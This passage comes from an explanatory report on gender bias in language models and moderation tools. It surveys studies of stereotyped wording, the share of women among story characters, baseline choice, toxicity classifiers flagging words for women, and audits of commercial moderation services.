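where $d(S, W)$ is the average distance in meaning from each word in $S$ to the nearest word in $W$. A negative score means that the words are closer to those for requested women. If gender made no difference to the descriptions, unrequested women and men would get about the same score. They did not, in any of the three models, even with pronouns removed. On average the pattern was stronger in GPT-4o-mini than in the older GPT-3.5.

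This is solid evidence of a difference, but a statistically significant word may be only slightly more common in texts about one gender, and the researchers sorted the words into stereotypes themselves. Some of the categories are also debatable. For example, they count the near-absence of mental-health words from texts about men as a stereotype, which it is, but it mostly affects men.

The final version of *More of the Same*, published at the NeurIPS conference, warns developers against raising representation "naively", because a model that writes about women more often but describes them as before produces more stereotyped descriptions in total. For example, if a model describes 20% of its female engineers in terms of their looks, it produces 60 such descriptions when 300 of 1,000 engineers are women and 140 when 700 are. But the rate per woman is the same in both cases, and judged by the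 total alone, a model could improve by leaving women out altogether, so both the total and the rate are needed.

More recent models show the same division of traits in a different task. Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek-R1. They prepared 150 requests for personal messages, such as one asking a coworker to swap lunch shifts, and 150 for political arguments. Each request had two versions that differed only in whether the recipient was female or male. GPT-4o compared the two resulting texts on 19 qualities, giving each quality a score from −3 to 3. It scored every pair twice, once in each order, so that any bias toward the first text would cancel out.

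In all the models, text addressed to women was more affectionate, polite and emotional and put more emphasis on relationships, while text addressed to men was more direct, relied more on logic and stressed competence and results. For example, when Llama 3.3 wrote to persuade a brother to learn a language, it described a "game-changer" for careers and travel. Its message to a sister described quality time together and an "exciting journey".

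Pauli and colleagues summarise each model with a gender gap,

$$G = \sum_{j=1}^{19} |D_j|,$$

where $D_j$ is the average difference on quality $j$. GPT-5 had a significantly larger gap in personal messages than the older GPT-4.1, so newer was not better here. The comparison for political arguments covers fewer models, because GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.1 refused many of those requests.

Because these messages address women rather than describe them, they reflect a model's assumptions about what will work on a woman. The model had no information about the sister except that she was a sister, so it could not have been tailoring the message to her tastes, though many people might well prefer the warmer version. The study's weaker point is its judge, GPT-4o, which may share the stereotypes it is supposed to detect, although Pauli and colleagues ran several checks on its reliability.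 A significant result over 150 pairs shows a consistent lean, but it does not show that a reader would notice the lean in a single message.

### How often women appear

In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.2, to write the opening of a story about a person in a given occupation. They prompted each model 75 times for each of 106 occupations, starting a new conversation each time. They identified gender from the main character's name because some stories were in the first person and contained no useful pronouns. Women were the main characters in between 65% and more than 80% of the stories, depending on the model. At least 80% of the characters were women in 35 occupations, while men reached that share in only five. By contrast, GPT-2 XL, which predates routine training on human feedback, made men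 the main characters in 82% of its stories.

The second half of the title refers to a ranking of the occupations by their share of male characters. Chen and colleagues compared each model's ranking with US labour statistics and with a 2003 study in which people rated how male or female each job seemed. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. All ten models' rankings were closer to the ratings than to the statistics. For Google's Gemma 2 27B, tau was 0.72 with the ratings and 0.62 with the statistics, but for GPT-4o the gap was very small (0.57 and 0.54). The models had shifted almost every occupation towards women but largely kept the stereotypical order.

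Other studies also found a surplus of women, but they differ on its size. Mickel and colleagues found more women than men on average, even in most occupations that men dominate, though not among plumbers or carpenters. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), which covers 41 occupations and four models, describes the surplus of women relative to US labour statistics as modest. In the generated text, truck drivers, construction workers and electricians were even more likely to be men than they are in reality. Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, found a gap of only about 2% across occupations, and a surplus of women was more common than a surplus of men.

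Chen and colleagues and Mickel and colleagues both suspect that developers deliberately corrected an old bias and overshot, or that something similar happened. OLMo 3 allows a partial test of this idea. When the request left gender open, the odds of a female character rose with each later stage of training, to 2.31, 2.77 and finally 3.14 times those of the pre-trained model. If the pre-trained model had made half of its characters women, the final increase would bring the share to 76%. Gadhia and colleagues then searched the 2.1 million examples used in supervised fine-tuning for an explanation. Words for women were only 7.7% more common than words for men, and where the examples mentioned the 15 occupations, the worker was usually a man. Neither fact explains the shift, so although training after pre-training seems to be responsible, how it produces more women is unknown.

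### Where women disappear

If developers did correct for stereotypes about jobs, the correction may not affect stories whose characters have no jobs. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, tested this with stories about talking animals. They gave six models a line in which one of seven animals announces that it must go to a farm, kitchen, river or store, and asked for up to three more sentences. This produced 23,800 stories. They recorded which pronouns the model used for the animal, and counted "it", "they" and no pronoun as one category.

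| Writer | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral or no pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.2% | 1.8% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.7% | 1.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-4o | 40.2% | 2.8% | 57.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.3% | 3.8% | 62.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 27.9% | 0.2% | 71.9% |
| OLMo 3 | 11.5% | 3.2% | 85.3% |
| Human participants | 39.8% | 13.4% | 46.7% |

Only 513 of the 23,800 animals were female, and more than half of those were cats. Of 3,400 bears, eight were female. Finkley and colleagues conclude that the models were six times less likely than people to write a female animal. The comparison is slightly unfair because the human participants wrote only about the river. In the models' river stories, 2.8% of the animals were female, which puts the factor closer to five, and 31.6% were male, a smaller share than in the participants' stories. The participants were also readers of *The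 Pudding*, an online magazine of data journalism, not a representative sample of the population.

Even so, the gap is much larger than most effects in this field. Finkley and colleagues argue that neutrality widens it, because models that avoid gender still write many male characters but almost no female ones. They speculate that developers encourage neutral language as a safeguard, which may be true. OLMo 3 somewhat complicates their account, since it was the most neutral of the six models but had the second-highest share of female characters. Applying findings about female bears to women also requires a large inference. That inference is smallest for children's books, where animals often stand in for people and parents already use such models.

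The surplus of women can also disappear depending on the language of the request. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.1 and three adapted for India, Kenya or Nigeria. They used 22 roles: 12 occupations and 10 domestic tasks, such as caring for the elderly. They first asked each model who most often performs the role in a given country. Then they asked it for a film, podcast, short video or similar media in which a person of that nationality performs the role, and recorded the main character's gender. The requests were in English, Hindi, Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba.

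The models put the male share at 44% on average across the roles in their direct answers, but it was 66% in the media they wrote. The 22-point gap is approximate because the 44% depends on how the researchers converted answers such as "most often men" into percentages (they used 75%). On their scale from −2 (male) to +2 (female), the media were 0.72 points closer to male than the direct answers. For India, Kenya and Nigeria, this shift was small and not statistically significant when the requests were in English. It was four to six times as large in Hindi and Yoruba as in English, about twice as large in Swahili, and absent in Hausa.

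The most extreme role was cook, which went from 16% male in direct answers to 79% in generated media. In one sense this is the opposite of a stereotype, since a film about a man who cooks does not present cooking as women's work, but it also leaves women out. Kazemi and colleagues point out that film and television also underrepresent women, with about three men to every woman, and suggest that models learned the imbalance there. One model, UlizaLlama3, which was adapted for Swahili, instead generated more women in media than its direct answers implied. Its developers had trained it largely on conversations with pregnant women and new mothers.

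Kazemi and colleagues attribute the difference between these results and those of Chen and colleagues to the roles, the stated nationality, the language and the way of identifying gender. No experiment has yet varied these one at a time, so they remain possible explanations. For now, "models over-represent women" is a fair summary only for English stories about people in white-collar and caring jobs. None of these studies tested a model newer than GPT-5.1.

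### Small effects and results that favour women

In real conversations, stereotyping that depends on the user's name appears rare. Eloundou and colleagues ran their test of user names, described earlier, on requests that people had sent to ChatGPT. Without knowing which name had received which answer, GPT-4o judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype. Its ratings for gender correlated closely with those of human raters (0.86). For all six OpenAI models, the rate of harmful stereotypes on a random sample of English requests was below 0.1%. The highest rates were for writing stories, where GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%. The other five models stayed below 1% on every task. Biases were 3 to 12 times smaller after reinforcement learning than before.

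One request asked for five simple projects for "ece", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If Ashley gets the first and Anthony the second, the pair counts as a stereotype. Because the same pair can arise by chance, Eloundou and colleagues calculate a net rate by subtracting the cases in which the answers are reversed. They found that the two names did get different mixes of answers to this request, but that the difference vanished when they changed "5" to "some". Results from a single wording of a prompt may therefore not hold for other wordings.

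This is the strongest evidence that the problem is small in ordinary use, because it covers more than a million real requests. Many of those requests, though, concern grammar or code and leave little room for stereotypes. More importantly, the test measures first-person fairness, so a model that makes every nurse a woman for both Ashley and Anthony scores zero. The low rates therefore do not contradict Mickel and colleagues or Chen and colleagues, who measured what the model writes regardless of who asks.

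Some models also favour women when they make decisions. Eloundou and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Alex Tamkin and colleagues in which being a woman raised the odds of a favourable decision by about 34%, enough to turn a 50% chance into 57%. Gadhia and colleagues cite similar results for commercial models that ranked résumés. Other studies found discrimination against women. These decisions concern allocative harm rather than representational harm, and a model that favours a woman's application could still stereotype her, for example by describing her as nurturing.

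### Which baseline is right

Every claim that women appear too often or too rarely assumes a correct share. Researchers usually base that share on labour statistics, an equal split or what people in a country believe, and the choice can reverse a finding.

The same stories can over-represent men or women, depending on the baseline. A hypothetical model writes 100 stories about people in one occupation, and 52 of those people are men. The occupation matches the medians that Chen and colleagues report, so 47.3% of its workers are men according to US labour statistics, but the public thinks 56.5% are. The model's share of men is 4.7 percentage points above the labour statistics and 2 points above an equal split. It is also 4.5 points below the public's estimate, so a headline could accurately say that the model over-represents women.

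Labour statistics are based on real employment, but they also record the results of past discrimination, and a model that matches them will repeat those results. Gadhia and colleagues say they use the statistics as a reference point, not a target. The figures can also be wrong. Kazemi and colleagues surveyed 205 people in India about who does which job. The answers had a correlation of 0.89 with official figures for formal jobs such as doctor and engineer, but only 0.42 across all 12 occupations. The researchers attribute the mismatch to informal work, where official surveys tend to miss women.

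Using local opinion to define stereotypes avoids judging every country by American jobs. People in the United States think of secretaries as women and people in India think of them as men, so a story about a male secretary breaks the American stereotype but follows the Indian one. But a model tuned to local opinion would repeat whatever people currently believe, including beliefs that many of them are trying to change. The results also depend on who is surveyed. Kazemi and colleagues recruited through Facebook advertisements, which reached younger, more urban and more educated people, and their American sample had 30 members.

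Equal shares of women and men are easiest to defend in fiction, because stories don't have to match employment statistics and nothing is lost if half of all fictional engineers are women. Equal shares are wrong when the facts are fixed. Mickel and colleagues note that Google apologised when Gemini, asked for a portrait of an American Founding Father, produced people who appeared to be Black, Asian or Indigenous. The baseline should therefore depend on the request: current statistics for a question about who does a job now, the historical record for history, and something close to equality for an otherwise undescribed invented character. Eight female bears in 3,400 is too few by any proposed standard. Comparisons of how a model describes women and men in the same job mostly avoid the problem of choosing a baseline, because each group serves as the other's.

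A developer who adjusts a model towards one baseline may move it away from another. When Kazemi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to include balanced representation across genders, it overshot towards women. The correlation between its choices for the 22 roles and local opinion fell from 0.45 to −0.22, so it tended to cast women in roles that people associated with men, and vice versa. Asking the models to match the country's actual demographics avoided the overshoot but brought no reliable improvement.

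## Why toxicity classifiers react to words for women

Toxicity classifiers are one suspected cause of stereotyped or missing text about women, because they can learn to treat a word such as "woman" as a sign of abuse. Developers train a classifier on thousands of comments that people have labelled toxic or harmless, and it learns to rely on whatever features help predict the labels. These features can be insults, but they can also be neutral words that appear mostly in abusive comments.

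Suppose a training set has 1,000 comments, of which 100 are abusive. "Woman" appears in 30 abusive and 30 harmless comments, and "man" in 10 abusive and 90 harmless ones. A very simple classifier, known as naive Bayes, treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. For a comment that contains the word $w$, it calculates

$$\frac{P(\text{abusive})}{P(\text{harmless})} = \frac{n_{\text{abusive}}(w)}{n_{\text{harmless}}(w)} \times r,$$

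where $n$ counts the training comments that contain $w$, and $r$ is the combined evidence of the other words. With no other evidence ($r=1$), "woman" gives odds of 30 to 30, a 50% probability of abuse. "Man" gives 10 to 90, or 10%.

For the sentence "You are a good woman", suppose "you" is three times as frequent in abusive comments as in harmless ones, because insults usually address someone, and "good" is half as frequent. If the remaining words carry no information, $r$ is 1.5. The odds of abuse are 1.5 to 1, or 60%, and a threshold of 0.5 flags the sentence. "You are a good man" gets 14% and is not flagged. These counts are invented, but the sentence about a woman comes from *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Park, Shin and Fung, 2018), which reports that a classifier trained on an existing dataset labeled it sexist.

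Better classifiers take context into account and could learn that "woman" is harmless in most sentences, but only from harmless examples, as Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) explain in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. If the training data contain few harmless examples, a classifier that ignores context makes few errors in training, so training does little to correct this.

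The shortage of harmless examples often comes from how researchers collect abuse. Harmful posts make up at most 3% of tweets, according to *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022), so a random sample would contain very few. Researchers therefore search for words that tend to accompany abuse. Park and colleagues used one dataset that had been collected by searching Twitter for terms such as "feminazi", and a third of its 18,000 tweets were sexist. A classifier trained on such a collection gets many abusive examples that mention women and few harmless ones.

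### The first evidence

Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw noticed that early toxicity classifiers gave high scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". In the training data, 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles, "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. If about 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test data, then about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. "Feminist" was equally common in toxic comments and in comments overall (0.05%). The study is good evidence that classifiers learn to treat a word as toxic when it is overrepresented in toxic training comments, but its word counts do not show that words for women were affected.

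Park and colleagues tested for gender bias by filling templates such as "You are a (adjective) (identity term)" with gendered words and with offensive or inoffensive adjectives. This produced 576 pairs of sentences that differed only in gender. They trained three types of neural network on the sexist tweets. The false positive rate was 14 to 37 percentage points higher for sentences with female words, depending on the network and on how it represented words. When the classifiers were trained instead on 60,000 tweets covering many kinds of abuse, the gap was at most 4.5 points. The gap therefore depended more on the training data than on the design of the classifier.

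However, the large gaps come from classifiers that did poorly on the test, separating abusive from harmless templates little better than chance. This was partly because they were trained to detect sexism, while the templates also included general insults such as "stupid". That mismatch would explain why a classifier missed an insult to a man, but not why it flagged a compliment to a woman.

The labels can also introduce errors, because people disagree about what is toxic. In *Like trainer, like bot?* (2017), Binns, Veale and colleagues used Wikipedia comments that had each been rated by ten people. On average, women rated comments as slightly less toxic than men did, and women agreed with each other less than men did. Binns and colleagues trained ten classifiers on men's ratings, ten on women's and ten on a balanced mix, then tested each against both men's and women's ratings.

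They conclude that classifiers trained on men's ratings and those trained on women's both made more false positives when measured against women's judgments than against men's. Their published rates do not support this. Both kinds of classifier caught 42–43% of the comments that women considered toxic and 46–47% of those that men did, so they missed a larger share of what women objected to. Their accuracy on comments considered harmless was similar for both sexes. The experiment concerns whose standards classifiers follow, not how they treat text about women. It shows that replacing male raters with female ones would not by itself have produced a classifier that matched women's views.

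### Measures that disagree

The simplest measure is the difference in false positive rates, but it depends on the threshold, so researchers often use the AUC (area under the curve) instead. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmless text scores lower than a randomly chosen toxic one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The subgroup AUC is calculated only on texts about one group, so it measures how well the scores separate harmless from toxic text within that group.

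A classifier can have a perfect subgroup AUC for women and still flag too many harmless texts about them. The following scores are invented.

| Texts about | Harmless texts | Abusive texts |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.45, 0.65 | 0.80, 0.90 |
| Men | 0.10, 0.30 | 0.55, 0.75 |

In each row, every abusive text scores higher than every harmless one, so the subgroup AUC is 1 for both groups. But a threshold of 0.5 flags one of the two harmless texts about women and neither of the harmless texts about men.

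Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) proposed finer measures in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. One compares a group's harmless texts with toxic texts from the rest of the data. In the table, the toxic text scores higher in three of the four pairs, so this AUC is 0.75 for women, which exposes the problem. Another measure detects score shifts too small to put texts in the wrong order. It is the probability that a harmless text about the group scores higher than a harmless text from the rest of the data, minus one half. Zero means no shift, and 0.5 means the group's texts always score higher.

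Borkan and colleagues applied these measures to two versions of Perspective, using template sentences with 50 identity terms. In the first version, the shift for "homosexual" was 0.5, the worst possible value. The shift for "female" was −0.015, so harmless sentences with that word scored about the same as the rest, and the shift for "male" was −0.11. In a later version, both words scored lower than average, with a shift of −0.13 for "female" and −0.25 for "male". On these simple sentences, Perspective rated "female" as slightly more toxic than "male", but neither version confused harmless sentences containing "female" with toxic ones.

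The swap test changes only the words that identify the group and compares the scores. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, give the example of a classifier that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. A classifier $f$ passes their test if

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \epsilon$$

for every text $x$ and every swapped version $x'$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest difference the tester will accept.

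Some gender swaps change a comment's meaning, and a good classifier should then change its score. "Women belong in the kitchen" repeats an old argument for keeping women out of public life, while "Men belong in the kitchen" may be a joke about that argument. Garg, Perot and colleagues concentrated on harmless comments because they expected fewer such cases among them.

The result of a swap test can also depend on whether the tester compares scores or verdicts. In *When the Top Answer Decides*, Havinga (2026) swapped genders in questions put to six decision models, which are language models built to choose among fixed options. Five gave women significantly more favourable probabilities, but a swap changed the chosen answer in only 1–3.5% of cases. The same distinction applies to safety classifiers, which the study did not test, because blocking depends on verdicts while training rewards depend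 on scores.

### More abuse as a reason for a higher score

Women receive a lot of abuse online, so a higher toxicity score for text that mentions them might be a sound prediction. Borkan and colleagues published data that can partly test this. They had people label 1.8 million comments from online forums for toxicity, and about 450,000 of these for the identities mentioned. Of the comments that mentioned women, 13.68% were toxic, compared with 15.03% of those that mentioned men and 8.00% of all comments. In this collection, these rates would justify a higher score for comments that mention men than for comments that mention women. However, a toxic comment that mentions a woman may be attacking someone else, and forum comments may not resemble the private messages in which women receive abuse.

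When a program's only information about a comment is that it mentions a woman, the base rate justifies a toxicity probability of about 14% instead of 8%. If the program's scores are probabilities for ordinary comments, that is too low to be flagged at any common threshold. But if developers rebalance the training data so that half the comments are toxic, the same mention gets a probability of about 65%, even though what people post has not changed. A high score for the word "woman" can therefore reflect the training set accurately but overestimate how often real comments containing it are toxic.

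A classifier can also use the rest of the text. Comments that mention women are toxic more often than average because some of them contain insults and threats, but "I am a woman and I teach chemistry" contains neither. The relevant rate is the share of similar comments that are toxic, which is presumably close to zero. Scoring the sentence by the average for comments containing "woman" ignores the other words, which distinguish it from abuse.

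The objection is stronger against comparisons of false positive rates. If people write more borderline comments about women, a classifier can have a higher false positive rate for women without reacting to the gendered words. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments about women are borderline, and 70 of those are abusive. Among 1,000 comments about men, 50 are borderline, and 35 of those are abusive. All the other comments are plainly harmless. The classifier gives every borderline comment a score of 0.7, which matches the share that are abusive, and flags any comment that scores above 0.6. It wrongly flags 30 of the 930 harmless comments about women (3.2%) and 15 of the 965 about men (1.6%), even though swapping the gendered words would not change any score. A gap in false positive rates between unmatched collections of comments is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has learned to link words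 for women with toxicity. A swap test is much better evidence.

The effect of a raised score on people also depends on how the score is used. Dixon and colleagues point out that if a website deletes comments above a threshold, people lose the ability to discuss a flagged group. If moderators instead use the scores to decide which comments to review first, comments about that group may be published sooner. A modest base rate could reasonably guide which comments moderators review first, but it is not a good reason to delete any.

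### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to add the missing harmless examples. In the invented training set, 240 new harmless comments containing "woman" would bring the counts to 30 abusive and 270 harmless, the same ratio as for "man". If the new comments used "you" and "good" as often as the old harmless ones, the score for "You are a good woman" would fall from 60% to 14%.

Dixon and colleagues did this by adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to match the lengths of the comments in which the imbalance was worst. They summed the differences between each identity term's false positive rate and the overall rate. The total fell by 29%, from 74.13 to 52.94, while adding the same number of random passages slightly increased it. General accuracy barely changed. Borkan and colleagues later found that the version of Perspective built with this method had improved mainly on short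 comments, where its developers had added most of the new examples. It had not improved for groups such as Black and Asian people, for which they had added no examples.

Park and colleagues compared three remedies. The first used word representations from which Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed gender stereotypes, the second added a gender-swapped copy of the training tweets, and the third trained the classifier on the broader collection of abuse before training it on the sexist tweets. These are the results for one of their networks.

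| Remedy | Gap in false positive rates (percentage points) | AUC on the original tweets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4 | 0.887 |
| Altered word representations | 27.0 | 0.882 |
| Gender-swapped tweets | 4.0 | 0.879 |
| Broader abuse data first | 18.1 | 0.874 |
| Altered representations and swapped tweets | 2.7 | 0.873 |
| All three | 5.9 | 0.854 |

Gender-swapping accounted for most of the reduction in bias and lowered accuracy slightly. Altering the word representations alone did not help, probably because the classifier relearned the link from the tweets. The original tweets have the same imbalance as the training data, so some of the lost accuracy may have depended on the bias.

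Balancing the training data can raise false positive rates and widen the gap between comments that mention an identity and those that don't. In *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2020) trained classifiers on a set in which half the comments were toxic and half mentioned an identity. Their simplest classifier missed fewer toxic comments, but its false positive rate rose from 3% to 10% for comments that mentioned any identity and from 1% to 6% for the rest. The gap between the two rates doubled from two percentage points to four, although their ratio fell from 3 to 1.7.

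Garg, Perot and colleagues tried two other remedies. One, called "blindness", replaces every identity term with the same placeholder, and the other adds a penalty during training whenever swapping one identity term for another changes the score. Both made the classifier react less to identity terms without harming overall accuracy. *NLPGuard* (Greco, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) found that 23% of the words that most influenced a toxicity classifier concerned protected attributes such as sex, race and religion. Altering the training data cut the classifier's reliance on those words by 60% and slightly improved accuracy. But hiding identity terms completely would be a mistake, because a classifier that cannot tell which group a sentence mentions cannot recognise an insult that works only against women.

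Developers have since adapted these ideas to safety classifiers for language models. *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes using a language model to swap identity terms, including gendered ones, in a classifier's training data. People then removed bad examples, and the rest kept their original labels. In *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble* (2024), Sturman, Joshi and colleagues trained a small classifier to combine the outputs of three existing ones. They used balanced data and gave extra weight to the groups it treated worst. The variation in scores across swapped texts fell by 66.2% for hate and 61.9% for violence, while performance on the original test fell by 1.8% and 0.1%. These figures combine gender with race, religion and sexual orientation, so the improvement for women could be larger or smaller.

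### Tests from 2026

Recent tests give conflicting impressions. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three safety classifiers on sentences from the web. Llama Guard 3 flagged 30.1% of the sentences that mentioned women and 19.4% of those that mentioned men. MD-Judge flagged 43.3% and 31.3%, and Qwen3Guard flagged 56.5% and 42.1%. Stranisci and colleagues call this over-flagging.

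However, the sentences about women and men were not matched, and each had already been flagged by at least one training-data filter. One of those filters was a list of sexual words, which appeared in 61.4% of the sentences about women and 47.3% of those about men. The safety classifiers may therefore have been reacting to sexual vocabulary instead of the word "woman". If so, they would still remove more text about women, but swapping genders in the training data would not fix the problem. In a separate sample of 500 sentences, two student annotators would have kept 91.3% of what the classifiers flagged. Many of those sentences were chosen because the systems disagreed on them, so this figure is not an estimate of the usual error rate.

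In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) inserted each of seven groups, including women, trans people, Muslims and immigrants, into the same 421 templates from HateCheck, a set of test sentences published in 2021. Four current language models, including DeepSeek Flash and Hy4 Preview, classified each sentence as hateful or not. Differences in false positives between groups largely disappeared once the wording was the same. But Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about the other groups, and DeepSeek 4.4 points more often.

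This is the opposite of the error Park and colleagues found. The comparison also differs, because men were not among the seven groups and the models were general-purpose ones instructed to detect hate speech. The invented training set suggests one possible reason for the reversal. "Women" is much more common in harmless text than "immigrants" or "trans people", so a model trained on most of the web may treat it as weak evidence of hate. Older classifiers, trained on a few thousand tweets about "feminazis", lacked that exposure to harmless uses of the word.

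Wang and Song base their preferred explanation on the reasons the models gave. Hy4 described "I have so much disdain for these women" as strong personal dislike, but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech. This contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates in which Hy4 missed hate against women. A model's stated reason may not be what determined its answer, but the verdicts differed too. Adding a definition of hate speech that explicitly covers sex reduced the gap only slightly, to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, and neither change was statistically significant.

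## What audits of moderation services found

Companies that run chatbots and websites can use ready-made moderation services. Outsiders can audit these services by sending them thousands of texts and counting the errors, though they usually cannot inspect the training data or parameters. Three audits published in 2025 included women among the groups they compared. On harmless comments, most services wrongly flagged text about women slightly more often than text about men. On longer texts such as film synopses, the difference was reversed, and it was small or absent when only the gendered word changed.

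### Harmless comments and synopses

Proebsting and colleagues audited Perspective, Google Cloud's text moderation, OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard, and a prompt Anthropic publishes for using its Claude models as moderators. They ran 543,859 conventional texts through each of the five. These were mostly comments from online forums, with some tweets, posts from a white-supremacist forum and template sentences. They also ran 23,722 texts that they class as generative-AI data, although people wrote most of them. These are mainly synopses of films and television episodes, chosen because people ask chatbots for similar stories, plus a dataset OpenAI released for testing moderation. Each text could carry tags for any of nine groups: women, men, Christians, people of other religions, straight people, LGBT people, white people, non-white people and disabled people.

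Proebsting and colleagues' main measure is the suppression ratio, a group's false positive rate divided by the overall false positive rate. For example, Claude with Anthropic's prompt wrongly flagged 24.7% of the harmless generative-AI texts about men and about 8.34% of all harmless texts in that collection, so the ratio for men is 2.96. For services that return scores, they took the highest category score of each harmless text and divided the group's median by the median for all harmless texts.

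Ratios from the two collections are hard to compare because the highest possible ratio depends on the overall rate of wrongly flagged texts. OpenAI's service wrongly flagged about 20% of harmless conventional texts, so a group's ratio there could not exceed about 5, even if the service flagged all of that group's harmless texts. Its overall rate on the generative-AI texts was about 3%, so a ratio there could reach about 33.

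| Service | Women, conventional | Men, conventional | Women, generative-AI | Men, generative-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (flags) | 1.65 | 1.59 | 2.95 | 5.05 |
| OpenAI (scores) | 1.78 | 1.56 | 1.88 | 1.79 |
| Anthropic | 1.47 | 1.35 | 1.46 | 2.96 |
| Llama Guard | 1.41 | 1.33 | 0.51 | 1.49 |
| Google | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.58 |
| Perspective | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 1.22 |

On the conventional texts, the ratio for women is slightly higher than the ratio for men in every row. The ratios for OpenAI's service mean that it wrongly flagged about 33% of harmless texts about women and 32% of those about men. Both rates are far above the 20% average, so the larger difference is between texts that mention either sex and the rest.

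Proebsting and colleagues put Anthropic's overall false positive rate on conventional texts at 60%, which seems wrong. They also reported that its rate for white people was 1.97 times the overall rate, which would mean it flagged 118% of the harmless texts about them. Their counts of false positives suggest an overall rate of about 30%.

Some of these false positives may also be correct under the services' own rules. People had labelled the conventional texts for toxicity or hate, while most of the services also look for sexual content and violence. A calm comment about a rape trial could be labelled harmless and still fall under "violence". In its prompt, Anthropic also tells Claude to block "harmful misinformation or conspiracy theories", which may help explain why 35 of the 50 false positives sampled from Claude were about politics. Of the 50 sampled from OpenAI, 42 were about politics.

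### The odds of a wrong flag

A comment about women may also mention men, Muslims or white people, and long comments attract more errors from most services. Proebsting and colleagues used regression to separate these influences, again on harmless texts only. For services that return flags, the model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{women}}x_{\text{women}} + \beta_{\text{men}}x_{\text{men}} + \dots,$$

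where $p$ is the probability of a wrong flag and each $x$ is 1 if the text has that tag and 0 otherwise. The remaining terms cover the other seven tags, the text's length, which collection it came from, and whether it received its tag because of a slur or slang word. Raising $e$ to the power of a coefficient gives the factor by which the tag multiplies the odds of a wrong flag.

| Service | Coefficient, women | Odds multiplied by | Coefficient, men | Odds multiplied by |
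|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.65 | 1.91 | 0.28 | 1.33 |
| Llama Guard | 0.76 | 2.15 | 0.35 | 1.42 |
| OpenAI (flags) | 0.69 | 1.99 | 0.46 | 1.59 |

If Llama Guard has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging a comment that mentions neither sex, the chance is 19% for an otherwise identical comment with the tag for women and 14% for one with the tag for men.

For the services that return scores, the researchers fitted a regression in which each tag raises or lowers the score. The coefficient for women was again higher than the one for men with OpenAI (0.25 against 0.16) and Google (0.04 against −0.01). Perspective was the exception among the six models, as a mention of women lowered its score by 0.09 and a mention of men raised it by 0.05. Proebsting and colleagues note that Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, has worked on this problem for years. But Perspective's median scores for the two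 groups were almost the same on conventional texts, so the apparent advantage for text about women depends on which other features the regression holds constant.

The gap for OpenAI's flags is also wider in the regression, with odds of 1.99 against 1.59, than in the percentages, which are 33% against 32%. This could happen if comments about men more often carry other tags with high error rates, such as the tag for white people, because the regression attributes some of the errors to those tags.

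The regression doesn't control for a comment's topic. If comments about women more often discuss rape or abortion, the coefficient for women includes the effect of those topics on the services' errors. The regression is therefore good evidence that the services make more errors on harmless comments about women, but weak evidence that the word "woman" causes those errors.

### Why the synopses show the reverse

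On the generative-AI texts, men have the highest ratios for both OpenAI's flags and Anthropic. OpenAI's service wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless texts about men and 9% of those about women. The ratio for men is based on only 72 false positives, but its 95% confidence interval (4.09 to 6.16) lies entirely above the one for women (2.58 to 3.31), so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

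This is consistent with the regression, which pooled both collections. Conventional texts outnumber generative-AI texts by 23 to 1 overall and by about 68 to 1 among texts about men (53,526 to 784). The regression has a single coefficient for men across both collections, and its separate term for generative-AI texts lowers the odds for every group by the same factor. A reversal confined to the generative-AI texts would therefore hardly change the result.

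The reversal may have little to do with gender. OpenAI's dataset supplies 384 of the 784 generative-AI texts about men (49%) but only 400 of the 3,114 about women (13%). Most of the texts about women are film synopses. Suppose all the texts are harmless, and a service wrongly flags 30% of those from OpenAI's dataset and 3% of the synopses, whichever sex they mention. Its false positive rate would then be 16% for texts about men and 6% for texts about women.

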